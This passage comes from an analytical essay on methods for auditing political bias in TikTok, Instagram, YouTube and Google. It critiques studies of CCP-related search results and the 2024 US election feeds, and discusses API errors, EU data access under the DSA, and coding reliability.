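A scripted account has no friends and little history, and its behaviour leaves out most of what a real person does. In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, Ibrahim and colleagues used accounts that lasted about a week each, and they say their results cover only the earliest stage of a user's time on the platform. They also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their own side. This fits what the accounts recorded, though people's memories are weak evidence of what their feeds contained.

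Test accounts also fail often. The team attempted 567 runs, of which 323 were good enough to use. Some phones lost their internet connection, and TikTok flagged some accounts as bots. The Texas accounts were offline for weeks in late July and August. Stronger bot detection ended the work after 11 November, so the team could not study the period after the election.

Losses like these can distort a result as well as reduce the amount of data. If most of the missing Texas runs fall in one month, a comparison of Texas with New York is partly a comparison of different months, so researchers should report lost runs by group and date. A platform could also serve unusual content to accounts it suspects without blocking them, and researchers couldn't tell from the recordings alone.

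The material used to train an account can also affect the results. In the TikTok audit, independent creators ran more of the Republican channels, while officeholders ran more of the Democratic ones. The team matched the channels on followers and likes, but a difference between the two groups' feeds could still partly reflect TikTok treating politicians differently from independent creators.

### Browser extensions and donated data

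Volunteers' accounts reflect years of real behaviour, which test accounts lack. One way to collect data from them is a browser extension, a small program that volunteers install to copy items from the page as they load. A well-built extension records the order of the feed, the counts on display, and whether an item came into view. It can't record what appears in a phone app, which is a serious gap for a service like TikTok. It also tends to stop working when the platform redesigns its pages, sometimes without an obvious error, so an apparent drop in political posts may only mean that the extension no longer detects them.

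The other way is data donation. A volunteer asks the platform for a copy of their own records and passes it to researchers. These files can go back months or years and include phone use. But they often contain little more than links and dates, without each item's position or the number of likes it had at the time.

Both methods depend on who volunteers. People willing to share their viewing history with a university probably differ from those who aren't, and weighting the sample by age or party corrects only for differences the researchers have measured. Small panels can also miss rare material. Appel and colleagues found that 1% of Instagram's active users accounted for over 96% of the views of deceptive networks' posts. Even a random panel of 100 users would have a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including nobody from that 1%, and would then record almost no views of those posts.

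### Research interfaces and TikTok's wrong counts

A research interface, or API, lets a researcher's program request posts and their counts from a platform. It can cover far more posts than any set of accounts, but its view totals don't give a post's position or separate views in feeds from views in search. Access has also shrunk. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that X ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024.

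TikTok's interface returns both view counts and engagement, so researchers can use it to calculate engagement rates, but for a time its view counts were badly wrong. In *Beyond the margin of error*, Pearson, Silver and colleagues (2025) describe how two teams separately compared the interface with TikTok's website, one using videos about tobacco and the other using videos about elections. In data from before July 2024, the interface regularly gave view counts that were a hundredth of the website's figure or less. Likes, shares and comments also differed significantly, and some public videos were missing.

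Errors of this size can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a video has 50,000 likes and 1,000,000 views, an engagement rate of 5%. If the interface returns 10,000 views, the rate becomes 500%. Having more likes than views is an obvious sign of an error, but an error that turned 5% into 15% would make it look as if TikTok was limiting the reach of an unusually popular video.

TikTok later fixed the view and share counts. Tech Policy Press' *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* found only marginal differences after the fix and advised researchers who had collected data between March and July 2024 to consider collecting it again. However, collecting it again gives only current totals.

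Other checks give reasons to keep testing the interface. For *Tiktok's Research API*, AI Forensics requested data on 260,000 videos from donated records. The interface returned nothing for about one in eight, including advertisements and TikTok's official videos, although the investigators confirmed that the missing videos were public. *Harnessing big data hindered by bias* (Bai and Gu, 2026) compared the interface's results for 6,373 videos from 14 creators with manually collected data and outside analytics. The interface gave lower view counts but higher comment and share counts, which inflates comments per view.

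The best way to test a platform's research API is to start from what appears in the feed and check whether the API returns it. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) reconstructed what users see and compared it with what researchers can retrieve from TikTok's and Meta's APIs. An investigator can do the same on a small scale by looking up a few hundred recorded items in the API and checking which are missing and which have counts that don't match the recorded ones. If videos from one political side are missing more often, the API data will have a slant that the feed didn't have.

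### Legal access in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to data from services with at least 45 million users in the EU. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Article 40(12) of the Act covers public data, such as posts and their counts. Article 40(4) covers data the public can't see, including exposure logs and moderation records, as *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) explains. The 2021 argument about Facebook lacked exposure logs.

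As of mid-September 2026, nobody had obtained data through the second route, which opened in October 2025. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had still not approved any applications (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

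Applicants must belong to a research institution, study a "systemic risk" such as harm to elections, and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025). They must also be free of commercial interests, meet data-security standards, and apply separately for each platform. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that a team filed on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator, which handles most of the large platforms, rejected it nearly four months later for failing five of seven criteria, including sufficient proof of the team's independence and data security.

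Some applicants do get access to public data, but their chances depend on the platform. Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Approved teams don't always get the tool they asked for. In 2025 TikTok offered one group a more limited environment instead of the research interface, and the login details didn't work, according to KInIT's *When Research APIs Close the Door*.

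The Commission fined X €120 million in a decision that also sets out how it interprets Article 40, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The commitments it accepted from Meta on 30 November 2026 cover reports of illegal content and appeals against moderation, so they don't improve researchers' access. Its investigation into the visibility of political content on Meta's platforms continues, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

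### Labelling what was recorded

Before recorded posts can be used as evidence of a slant, someone has to decide which posts favour which side. The usual method starts with a written guide that defines each category and gives examples. For posts about a government, the categories might be favourable, critical, neutral and irrelevant. Two people then label the posts separately, and a third settles their disagreements. None of them should see the like counts or know which account received the post, since either could influence a borderline decision.

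The share of posts on which the two coders agree can flatter them. Suppose each coder labels 80% of posts irrelevant and 20% political. Two people who labelled at random in these proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the coders got beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree on 90% of posts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers should also report agreement for each category, because coders can agree on thousands of cooking videos and still disagree about most of the political ones. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two coders with the same politics may make the same mistakes.

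Hand-labelling hundreds of thousands of videos is rarely practical, so for the TikTok election audit, which recorded more than 280,000, the researchers combined the judgements of three language models and checked them against human labels. A vote among models removes some random errors, but models can make the same mistakes, so agreement with human labels is better evidence of accuracy than a unanimous vote. The human check should also compare error rates for favourable and critical videos. Suppose feeds contain 100 of each, and the models recognise 90% of the favourable videos but only 70% of the critical ones, perhaps because critics use more sarcasm. The study will then count 90 favourable videos and 70 critical ones, and report a slant that does not exist.

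The models in the TikTok audit read transcripts, so they missed messages in images or tone of voice. Taking transcripts from TikTok's research interface would have added another problem, because Bai and Gu found that the interface supplied them for only about 10% of the content they checked, and more often for American men's videos.

Rules about borderline material can matter more than coders' mistakes. News reports are often hard to classify. A report that police arrested protesters may contain no opinion and still leave a bad impression of the government. One coding guide might count all news as neutral, while another might classify each report by the impression it leaves.

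In an invented example, a search about a government returns 100 results. Thirty express favourable opinions and average 1,000 likes, while 20 express critical opinions and average 3,000. Forty are news reports averaging 500 likes, of which 10 leave a good impression of the government and 30 a bad one. The last 10 are irrelevant. The table shows the content ratio (the number of favourable items divided by the number of critical ones) and the engagement ratio (average likes on favourable items divided by average likes on critical ones).

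| | All news is neutral | News counts by impression |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable items | 30 | 40 |
| Critical items | 20 | 50 |
| Content ratio | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Engagement ratio | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Under the first rule, favourable items outnumber critical ones even though they get a third as many likes each, so it looks as if the platform is helping the government. Under the second, critical items are the majority and the gap between the two ratios is much smaller. Both rules are defensible, so careful researchers choose one before looking at the results and then report the results under both.

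### What to record for each item

The recording software should save the details below when an item appears. For searches, it should save how the search was made as well as the words used. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *TikTok just announced the data it’s willing to share. What’s missing?* found that some TikTok searches failed on the website but worked in the app.

| Record | Detail | Use |
|---|---|---|
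| Item | Link, author and a saved copy | Lets others check labels after a post disappears |
| Rank | Position in the feed or results, and which refresh | Separates the first result from the fiftieth |
| Time | Date, hour and time zone of the exposure | Matches items to outages, news and rule changes |
| Account | Age, location, history and assigned habits | Separates personal prediction from general treatment |
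| Query | Exact words, language, sort setting, app or website | Allows comparison within the same search |
| Views | Count when the item appears, and again later | Gives the engagement rate and helps identify trial showings |
| Likes | Count at the same two moments | Shows how much engagement came after the exposure |
| Comments | Count at the same two moments, with a sample of the text | Helps distinguish approval from anger |
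| Age | Time since the author posted the item | Prevents unfair comparison of new posts with old ones |
| Label | Each coder's or model's first answer, and the final one | Allows others to recalculate agreement and try another rule |

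## Comparing shares of content with shares of engagement

Once an investigator has labelled the recorded items and saved their engagement counts, the simplest test for favouritism is to divide the ratio of favourable to critical items by the ratio of their average likes or comments. A result of 1 means the mix of served content matches the average engagement each side gets. A result of 5 means favourable items are five times as common, relative to critical ones, as their average engagement would suggest.

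In the best-known study of this kind, *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs*, Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues (2025) asked whether TikTok's search hides criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. They work at Rutgers University and the Network Contagion Research Institute, a group that studies online propaganda and extremism. The press reported their findings in January 2025, days before the US Supreme Court heard a challenge to the law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app or face a ban.

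### How the researchers searched

In the first two weeks of July 2024, the team opened new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Each had a US internet address and a profile that gave the user's age as 16, and half were male and half female. The journal text gives 24 accounts on each platform, but a preliminary report from the Network Contagion Research Institute in August 2024 gives 24 in total. The smaller figure fits the design better, since it allows two accounts for each search term on each platform.

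Each account searched for only one term, so that one search could not affect another. The terms were "Uyghur", the name of a mostly Muslim minority that China has detained in large numbers; "Xinjiang", the region where most Uyghurs live; "Tibet"; and "Tiananmen", the Beijing square where the army crushed protests in 1989. The researchers wanted the first 300 results for each term on each platform, but some searches returned fewer. TikTok's search for "Tiananmen" returned 158. The total across all searches was 3,435 results.

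Two analysts labelled every result separately as favourable to the Party, critical of it, neutral or irrelevant, and a third settled disagreements. Within two weeks the team also collected the likes and comments on each item, because those were the only counts that all three platforms displayed. Adding up the four searches gives these shares:

| | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 24% (250) | 24% (287) | 31% (367) |
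| Critical | 8% (84) | 47% (569) | 29% (351) |
| Neutral | 15% (158) | 24% (283) | 29% (352) |
| Irrelevant | 53% (548) | 5% (61) | 10% (125) |

TikTok returned less critical content and more irrelevant results than the other two platforms, but its share of favourable content was not unusually high. That share was the same as Instagram's, and for "Xinjiang" it was about half that of the other two platforms. The researchers had also predicted that TikTok would show more neutral content and that all three platforms would show more favourable than critical content, but neither prediction held. If the results reflect bias, TikTok was suppressing criticism rather than promoting favourable content.

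### The ratios and what the researchers inferred

Finkelstein and colleagues list the ratios side by side. The last two columns below, added here, divide the content ratio by each engagement ratio.

| | Content ratio | Likes ratio | Comments ratio | Quotient, likes | Quotient, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 250 : 84 = 2.98 | 28,152 : 113,767 = 0.25 | 439 : 1,709 = 0.26 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
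| Instagram | 287 : 569 = 0.50 | 413 : 3,168 = 0.13 | 11 : 56 = 0.20 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| YouTube | 367 : 351 = 1.05 | 3,483 : 8,336 = 0.42 | 535 : 1,610 = 0.33 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

On TikTok, favourable videos outnumbered critical ones by almost three to one, but the critical ones had four times as many likes on average. The researchers argued that engagement could not explain this mix, since the favourable videos should have had more likes if TikTok served more of them because its users enjoyed them more.

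The researchers also considered whether TikTok simply attracts people who are fonder of China. If it did, favourable videos should do better relative to critical ones on TikTok than elsewhere. But TikTok's likes ratio of 0.25 falls between Instagram's 0.13 and YouTube's 0.42, so by this measure its users are not unusually favourable to China. The researchers concluded that the results "strongly" suggest that TikTok suppresses criticism of the Party. Their closing discussion was more cautious, describing a "distinct possibility" that TikTok is a vehicle for propaganda.

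The comparison across platforms is the best part of this argument. All three quotients are well above 1, so the same test applied to Instagram alone would imply that Meta is helping Beijing. The researchers raise the possibility that the American platforms have a modest slant towards the Party. A simpler explanation is that even an unbiased search would produce a quotient above 1 on this subject. Tourist boards and state media can produce many pleasant videos of Tibet whether or not anyone likes them, and those videos would raise the quotient on every platform.

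Comparing platforms removes the effect of anything they share. Measured by likes, TikTok's quotient is about three times Instagram's and five times YouTube's, and measured by comments it is 3.5 to 5 times theirs. Critics of the paper therefore have to explain the gap by something that differs between TikTok and the other two platforms.

### An unbiased search with the same ratios

The supply of videos may differ. Suppose a platform holds 1,000 favourable videos about a region and 120 critical ones. Its search ignores politics and returns every matching video with more than 10,000 likes. It returns 225 of the favourable videos, which average 25,000 likes, and 75 of the critical videos, which average 100,000. The content ratio is 3, the likes ratio is 0.25 and the quotient is 12, the same as TikTok's.

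In this case, favourable videos fill the results because there were many more of them to begin with, not because anyone suppressed critical ones. A critical video had a better chance of appearing (62.5%) than a favourable one (22.5%).

Now suppose the platform holds 400 critical videos, and its owner secretly raises the threshold for them to 50,000 likes but leaves it at 10,000 for favourable videos. Seventy-five critical videos pass, with an average of 100,000 likes each. At the 10,000-like threshold, 250 would have passed.

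| | Same bar for all | Higher bar for critical videos |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable videos on the platform | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Critical videos on the platform | 120 | 400 |
| Likes a favourable video needs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Likes a critical video needs | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Favourable videos returned, with average likes | 225 (25,000) | 225 (25,000) |
| Critical videos returned, with average likes | 75 (100,000) | 75 (100,000) |
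| Quotient | 12 | 12 |

An outsider sees only the last three rows, which are identical. The test is flawed because it uses the average likes of the videos that got in, while bias would be a difference in what videos needed to get in. The same problem arises in university admissions. If the women on a course have higher average marks than the men, the university may have required higher marks from women, or a few brilliant women may have applied. To distinguish between these explanations in the case of videos, an investigator has to check whether critical videos rank lower than favourable ones with similar engagement.

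Differences in supply can also make the comparison across platforms misleading. A second, hypothetical platform might have the same 10,000-like threshold, pass rates and average likes, and differ only in what people had uploaded: 400 favourable videos and 160 critical ones. Its search would return 90 favourable and 100 critical videos, giving a content ratio of 0.9 and a quotient of 3.6, which is close to Instagram's real figure.

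The study has no count of the videos available on each platform, but the results for "Uyghur" suggest that supply matters a great deal. On YouTube, 49% of results for that term were favourable, against 17% on TikTok. According to the institute's preliminary report, a single account supplied about 40% of YouTube's results for the term. Without that account, YouTube's content ratio for all four searches would be roughly 0.7 instead of 1.05.

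A shortage of critical videos on TikTok would not necessarily clear the company of bias. Moderators might have deleted them, or activists might have posted elsewhere because they expected deletion. In either case, the search ranking could be neutral even if the platform was hostile to criticism. TikTok also very likely held more videos critical of Chinese policy in Xinjiang than the seven its search returned among 208 irrelevant ones. Someone could have checked by finding critical videos through hashtags or activists' own pages, then searching for "Xinjiang" to see whether they appeared.

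### What the like counts measure

The study collected videos only from search, but their likes came from all over TikTok, so the like counts don't show how well a video suited the query. Only people who saw a video could like it, so the 84 critical videos must have reached at least 113,767 people each on average, many of them possibly through TikTok's own feed. If the company was hiding criticism, it still let these videos reach a large audience.

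The argument also requires that TikTok's search normally favours videos with high engagement. Finkelstein and colleagues describe this as typical, citing internal documents about the "For You" feed that list likes, comments, playtime and whether someone played the video. A feed has no query to match, so these documents don't show how TikTok's search ranks videos.

A few hits could also account for the fourfold difference in average likes. The 84 critical videos had about 9.6 million likes between them. If two of those videos had 3.6 million each, the other 82 would average about 28,700, almost exactly the same as the average for the favourable videos. The paper's tables don't rule this out, because they give averages but no medians. The data are online, so anyone can recalculate the ratios with medians or without the largest hits.

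Combining the four searches also distorts the comparison. Three quarters of TikTok's critical videos came from the searches for "Tiananmen" and "Uyghur", but only 37% of its favourable ones did. If videos on those two subjects get more likes whatever their politics, critical videos will look more popular than they are within any one search. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even in the most extreme case, where favourable and critical videos got equal likes within each search and only the Tiananmen videos got any likes, the combined likes ratio would be 0.46, not 0.25. The content ratios also vary widely, from 1.4 for "Tiananmen" to 10.3 for "Xinjiang", so four separate tests would have been more informative than one.

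In its preliminary report, the Network Contagion Research Institute partly addressed this problem by comparing views with likes. It found that the "views-to-likes ratio" on TikTok was 87% lower for critical videos than for favourable ones. If that ratio is views divided by likes, critical videos got nearly eight times as many likes per view, so their high like totals did not come from being shown more. The journal version uses only likes and comments because Instagram did not supply view counts.

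This result supports the researchers' case better than the totals do, because likes per view are closer to what a ranking system is designed to predict. But personalized prediction could also produce it. Uyghur activists' videos shown mainly to sympathetic viewers will get few views but a high rate of likes, while a travel video shown to everyone will get a lower rate. Also, in the preliminary report, critical videos' advantage in likes was nearly two to one, not four to one. The two versions use partly different data, and the figure doubled between them, which is a reason to check how much it depends on particular videos.

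### Labels and accounts

The favourable category includes open propaganda, such as denials of the Tiananmen massacre, but also official travel promotion, scenic views of the square that don't mention the massacre, idyllic films of Tibetan village life, and videos of Uyghur food and dance. The researchers counted travel and cultural videos as favourable because earlier work by an Australian research institute describes travel influencers whom Chinese authorities manage behind the scenes. But a coder usually can't tell from one video whether anyone managed its maker, so some of the 250 favourable videos on TikTok may be ordinary holiday films. On a platform full of travel clips, counting such clips as favourable would raise the content ratio even if nobody had any political purpose.

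News about Tiananmen anniversaries counted as neutral because reporting an event isn't the same as condemning it. This choice did not create the difference between platforms. If every neutral "Tiananmen" result counted as critical instead, the content ratio for that search would fall to 0.95 on TikTok, 0.21 on Instagram and 0.09 on YouTube.

The coders agreed least about results for "Xinjiang", giving the same label to 90% of them on TikTok, 75% on Instagram and 74% on YouTube. These percentages don't correct for agreement by chance, as Cohen's kappa does. If both coders used the four labels in their final proportions, kappa would be about 0.79 on TikTok, 0.62 on Instagram and 0.57 on YouTube. Agreement was weakest on the platforms TikTok is compared with. The published disagreement rate for YouTube's "Tibet" results also changed, from 21% in the Network Contagion Research Institute's August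 2024 report to 1% in the journal paper. For "Uyghur", the two versions almost match.

TikTok's public reply focused on the experiment's fake accounts. Spokesperson Michael Hughes told Gizmodo, in *Ahead of SCOTUS Hearing, Study Finds TikTok Is Likely Vehicle for Chinese Propaganda*, that fake accounts which use the app in a prescribed way don't reflect what real users experience. He called the experiment "clearly engineered to reach a false, predetermined conclusion" and said outside analysts had already debunked the institute's earlier research.

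Hughes is right that a new account with no history is a poor guide to what an established user sees, and the researchers list this as a limitation. But they treated new Instagram accounts in much the same way, and those accounts got far more critical results than the TikTok accounts, which a general objection to test accounts doesn't explain. The comparison with YouTube is less even because, according to the Network Contagion Research Institute, the researchers used phones to save every video on TikTok and Instagram, but on YouTube they used a computer and hovered over each video in a list. Saving a video is an engagement signal, so the accounts were not as passive as the design intended.

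In the paper's limitations section, the researchers also acknowledge that they did not register their predictions in advance. They call the findings preliminary until independent teams repeat them, and say they can only speculate about the cause. ByteDance might be trying to please the Party or yielding to direct pressure, or the pattern might be an accident of how TikTok designed its search.

For a third part of the paper, the researchers surveyed 1,214 American adults about their opinions. People who spent more time on TikTok rated China's human rights record more favourably, with a correlation of 0.33 (on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation for Instagram was 0.28, and the difference was not statistically significant. The relationship with TikTok remained, but was much weaker, after the researchers adjusted for age, politics and use of other platforms.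 The survey can't show whether TikTok changed people's views or attracted people who already held them. It also provides no evidence about how TikTok ranks videos.

### The earlier report on hashtags

The debunking that Hughes mentioned concerns a different study, the Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023), which counted posts with certain hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. For ordinary political and pop-culture hashtags, Instagram had about twice as many posts as TikTok, roughly in line with its larger user base. For hashtags on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, Instagram had more than ten times as many. The institute saw a "strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to China's interests.

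For hashtags about Tibet and the Dalai Lama, the report found 37.7 Instagram posts for each one on TikTok. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, objected that the report counted every post since each platform began. Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017, so Instagram had seven more years to collect posts about Tibet, including years when Americans were more interested in it. Cato pointed to surges of American interest in April 2008 and December 2016, though only the second directly supports its argument, because Instagram didn't exist in 2008. Cato also noted that Instagram's users are older, and people who were students during the 2008 unrest in Tibet may still post about it more than today's teenagers do.

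Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* added that the ratio of Instagram to TikTok posts also varied widely among ordinary hashtags. There were 19.4 Instagram posts tagged #Potus for each one on TikTok, but only 0.6 for #Trump2024. The average of about two to one therefore hid large differences that had nothing to do with China. The magazine also noted that the number of posts with a hashtag doesn't show how many people saw them.

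These objections are strong against the hashtag report, but most don't apply to the 2025 paper. It looks at what a search returned in one fortnight, not at every post ever made, and it compares favourable with critical videos within each platform, so Instagram's greater age and size don't by themselves produce a high quotient for TikTok. The difference in users' ages could still affect what people upload and like. Both critics said that a flawed study doesn't prove TikTok innocent. Cato asked for a new study limited to years when both platforms existed. The 2025 researchers recorded the upload date of every video, so their data would allow that restriction.

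### A Polish follow-up and a new owner in the United States

NASK, a Polish state research institute, has since repeated half of the test. Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek (2026), in *Algorithm Manipulation*, opened six new TikTok accounts with Polish internet addresses and searched in Polish for six terms. They used three accounts for each term and recorded the first 20 results twice a week from 16 July to 16 October 2025, collecting 9,593 results in total. Unlike the American team, they separated factual criticism of China from abuse of China or its people, and they found almost no abuse.

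| Search term (in Polish) | Pro-China | Critical | Neutral | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 59% | 1% | 37% | 3% |
| Tibet | 45% | 1% | 40% | 14% |
| Tiananmen Square massacre | 6% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Taiwan | 0% | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| Human rights in China | 35% | 34% | 1% | 30% |
| Re-education camps in China | 1% | 10% | 0% | 89% |

The Polish results for Xinjiang and Tibet resemble the American ones, with many travel videos and hardly any criticism. The search for re-education camps mostly returned unrelated videos about topics such as weight loss and recycling, which is consistent with the irrelevant results in the American study. Other searches returned much more criticism than the American ones. In the American study, 20% of TikTok's results for "Tiananmen" were critical, compared with 77% in the Polish study, which searched for "Tiananmen Square massacre". A video that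 uses the word "massacre" is unlikely to be a travel advertisement, so the wording of a query can greatly change the content ratio.

Krzyśpiak and colleagues conclude that a Polish user who looks up sensitive subjects, including human rights and re-education camps, would get overwhelmingly pro-Chinese content. Their figures don't support this, since results on human rights were evenly split and 94% of the relevant results on the camps were critical. They also suggest that TikTok may leave Tiananmen uncensored as a "safety valve" to deflect accusations of bias. If both a lack of criticism and plenty of it can be taken as signs of manipulation, no search result could count against the theory.

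The total of 9,593 also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because the same video could be counted many times. The researchers recorded results for each term from three accounts on 27 days, so a video that stayed in the top 20 throughout would appear 81 times. The 1,620 results for Xinjiang could come from as few as 20 videos. The repeated searches do show that the pattern lasted for three months, which the American study could not. But the researchers recorded no likes or views and searched no other platform, so nobody can use their data to calculate an engagement ratio or tell whether TikTok differed from its competitors. They also say they can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the many propaganda channels on the platform.

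Both studies use data collected before January 2026, when a joint venture took over TikTok's US business. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15% of the venture, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The venture is responsible for moderating content and for retraining and testing the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, which Oracle stores. The 2024 searches are therefore evidence about TikTok under ByteDance. Repeating them with American accounts would test TikTok under the venture, but a difference from 2024 could reflect the new managers' choices, two more years of uploads, or both.

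### What the same people saw and clicked on Google

In a study of partisan news on Google Search, published in *Nature*, Robertson and colleagues (2023) avoided several of these problems by recording exposure and engagement for the same people. During the 2018 and 2020 US elections, volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the links Google showed them, the links they clicked and the other websites they visited. The researchers scored news sites by political leaning and reliability, and surveyed the volunteers about their own politics.

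In both years, the news sites people clicked on or visited were less reliable than the sites Google had shown them and matched their politics more closely. The researchers concluded that people's own choices, more than Google's ranking, drove their engagement with partisan and unreliable news.

As in the TikTok study, the gap is toward more engagement than the search results would suggest, with critical videos on TikTok and partisan news on Google. Finkelstein and colleagues took their gap as a sign of suppression, while Robertson and colleagues took theirs as a sign of user choice. Someone who applied the ratio test mechanically would conclude that Google suppresses partisan news. Google may in fact rank some of it lower because it is unreliable, and many people would approve. Whether such a gap counts as bias depends on what an unbiased search ought to return, which can't be determined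 from likes or clicks.

Google's users could click only on results that the researchers had also recorded, which makes the comparison much cleaner than one based on TikTok's public totals. Suppose a woman sees 100 results, 20 of them from partisan sites, and clicks on ten, four of them partisan. Partisan sites make up 20% of what she sees and 40% of what she clicks. She clicks on one in five of the partisan results and about one in thirteen of the others. Researchers can calculate both rates because they have a record of what she saw as well as what she clicked. For the TikTok videos, nobody outside the company knows how many people saw each one in search or how many of those people liked it.

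Recording the same people doesn't remove every difficulty. The ranking still influences the clicks that the researchers compared it with. People also choose their own queries, and someone who searches for a partisan slogan will see different sites from someone who searches for a candidate's name. When a whole website is given one score, its football reports and its editorials count the same.

The findings also describe Google as it was in 2018 and 2020. Google now places AI-written answers above many of its results, and people who read one may not click on anything. Anyone repeating the study would have to save each answer's text and linked sources, and find a way to measure engagement with answers people read without clicking.

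## Simulating a feed ranked by engagement alone

The ratio test has no good standard for what an unbiased platform would show. A second test is meant to provide one. It compares the real feed with a simulated feed ranked by engagement alone. If the two have the same political mix, engagement is enough to explain that mix. If the real feed leans further to one side, something else must have contributed.

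Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues applied this test to TikTok's "For You" feed in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (*Nature*, 2026). The simulation details below come from the 2025 preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues, which gives slightly different figures in places.

### How the audit worked

Each week from 30 April to early November 2024, the team set up 21 new TikTok accounts on 21 phones. In each of New York, Texas and Georgia, three accounts posed as Democrats and three as Republicans. The other three, in Georgia, had no political leaning. The phones were not in those states, so the team gave them false GPS positions and internet addresses.

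Each partisan account first watched up to 400 videos from channels on one side, for a minute each. After a day's rest, it spent six days on the feed, watching ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week and cut both records to the length of the shorter one. They dropped pairs with fewer than 150 videos, which left 323 runs over 27 weeks. They publicly registered their plan before analysing the data, but only shortly before data collection ended.

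According to the *Nature* article, Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did from theirs. Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side, most of it attacks on Democrats. In the preprint, the first figure is 11.8% (abstract) and the second is 8.0% (introduction). The next table adds up the preprint's figures for each state, as shares of the political videos each group received.

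| | Own side, Republican-trained | Own side, Democratic-trained | Other side, Republican-trained | Other side, Democratic-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 58.7% | 39.7% | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| New York | 51.6% | 37.0% | 9.1% | 16.4% |
| Texas | 57.4% | 34.2% | 7.7% | 18.4% |

The own-side gaps in the table are wider than 11.5 points in every state, perhaps because the researchers averaged week by week for their headline figures. The gap is narrower when own-side videos are counted as a share of the whole feed, because Democratic-trained accounts received more political videos overall. In New York, own-side videos made up 11.2% of all transcribed recommendations for Republican-trained accounts and 9.8% for Democratic-trained ones.

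The imbalance varied by subject. Videos from the other side were concentrated in immigration, crime and foreign policy for Democratic-trained accounts, and in abortion for Republican-trained accounts. The two versions of the study differ on which channels were responsible. The *Nature* article says the asymmetries were concentrated among Republican channels with a large reach. The preprint found that 27% of recommendations of Donald Trump's videos went to Democratic-trained accounts, while 15% of recommendations of Kamala Harris's videos went to Republican-trained accounts. But its regression suggested that less popular channels were recommended to accounts trained on the other party even more often.

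### Drawing a feed by lot

The researchers measured the political mix by its skew, which is the share of Republican-aligned videos minus the share of Democratic-aligned ones. A video counts as Republican-aligned if it supports Republicans or attacks Democrats. The skew ranges from −1 (only Democratic-aligned videos) to +1 (only Republican-aligned videos). The observed skew was 0.204.

To simulate a feed for a given week, the researchers took the videos their accounts had seen up to that point and randomly drew the same number of videos as an account had watched. A video with twice as many likes had twice the chance of being drawn. They repeated each draw 100 times and averaged the results.

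Here is an invented pool of six videos. "Recommendations" means the number of times TikTok showed the video.

| Video | Leaning | Likes | Recommendations | Chance per draw, by likes | Chance per draw, by likes per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Republican | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 25% | 10% |
| B | Republican | 10,000 | 100,000 | 5% | 20% |
| C | Republican | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5% | 40% |
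| D | Democratic | 70,000 | 1,400,000 | 35% | 10% |
| E | Democratic | 40,000 | 800,000 | 20% | 10% |
| F | Neutral | 20,000 | 400,000 | 10% | 10% |

One draw of ten videos, weighted by likes, might pick A three times, C once, D three times, E twice and F once. This gives four Republican-aligned videos and five Democratic-aligned ones, for a skew of −0.1. Over many draws, the average skew would approach 0.35 − 0.55, or −0.2. If a real account received five Republican-aligned videos, three Democratic-aligned and two neutral, its skew would be +0.2, and likes could not explain it.

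Weighting the same pool by likes per recommendation instead gives an average of 0.70 − 0.20, or +0.5, which makes the real feed look as if it favours Democrats. Because the result depends heavily on the weighting, the researchers tried many.

They built 16 models. Nine used a measure of the video, such as its likes, comments, shares or plays. Four used a measure of the channel, such as its followers, and three combined several measures. For some models they allowed for exposure by dividing likes or comments by recommendations, which they estimated by subtracting a video's shares from its plays. They ran each model once as it stood and twice with a penalty for older videos, which makes 48 versions. (The preprint's methods section counts 39, and its table of results lists 54.)

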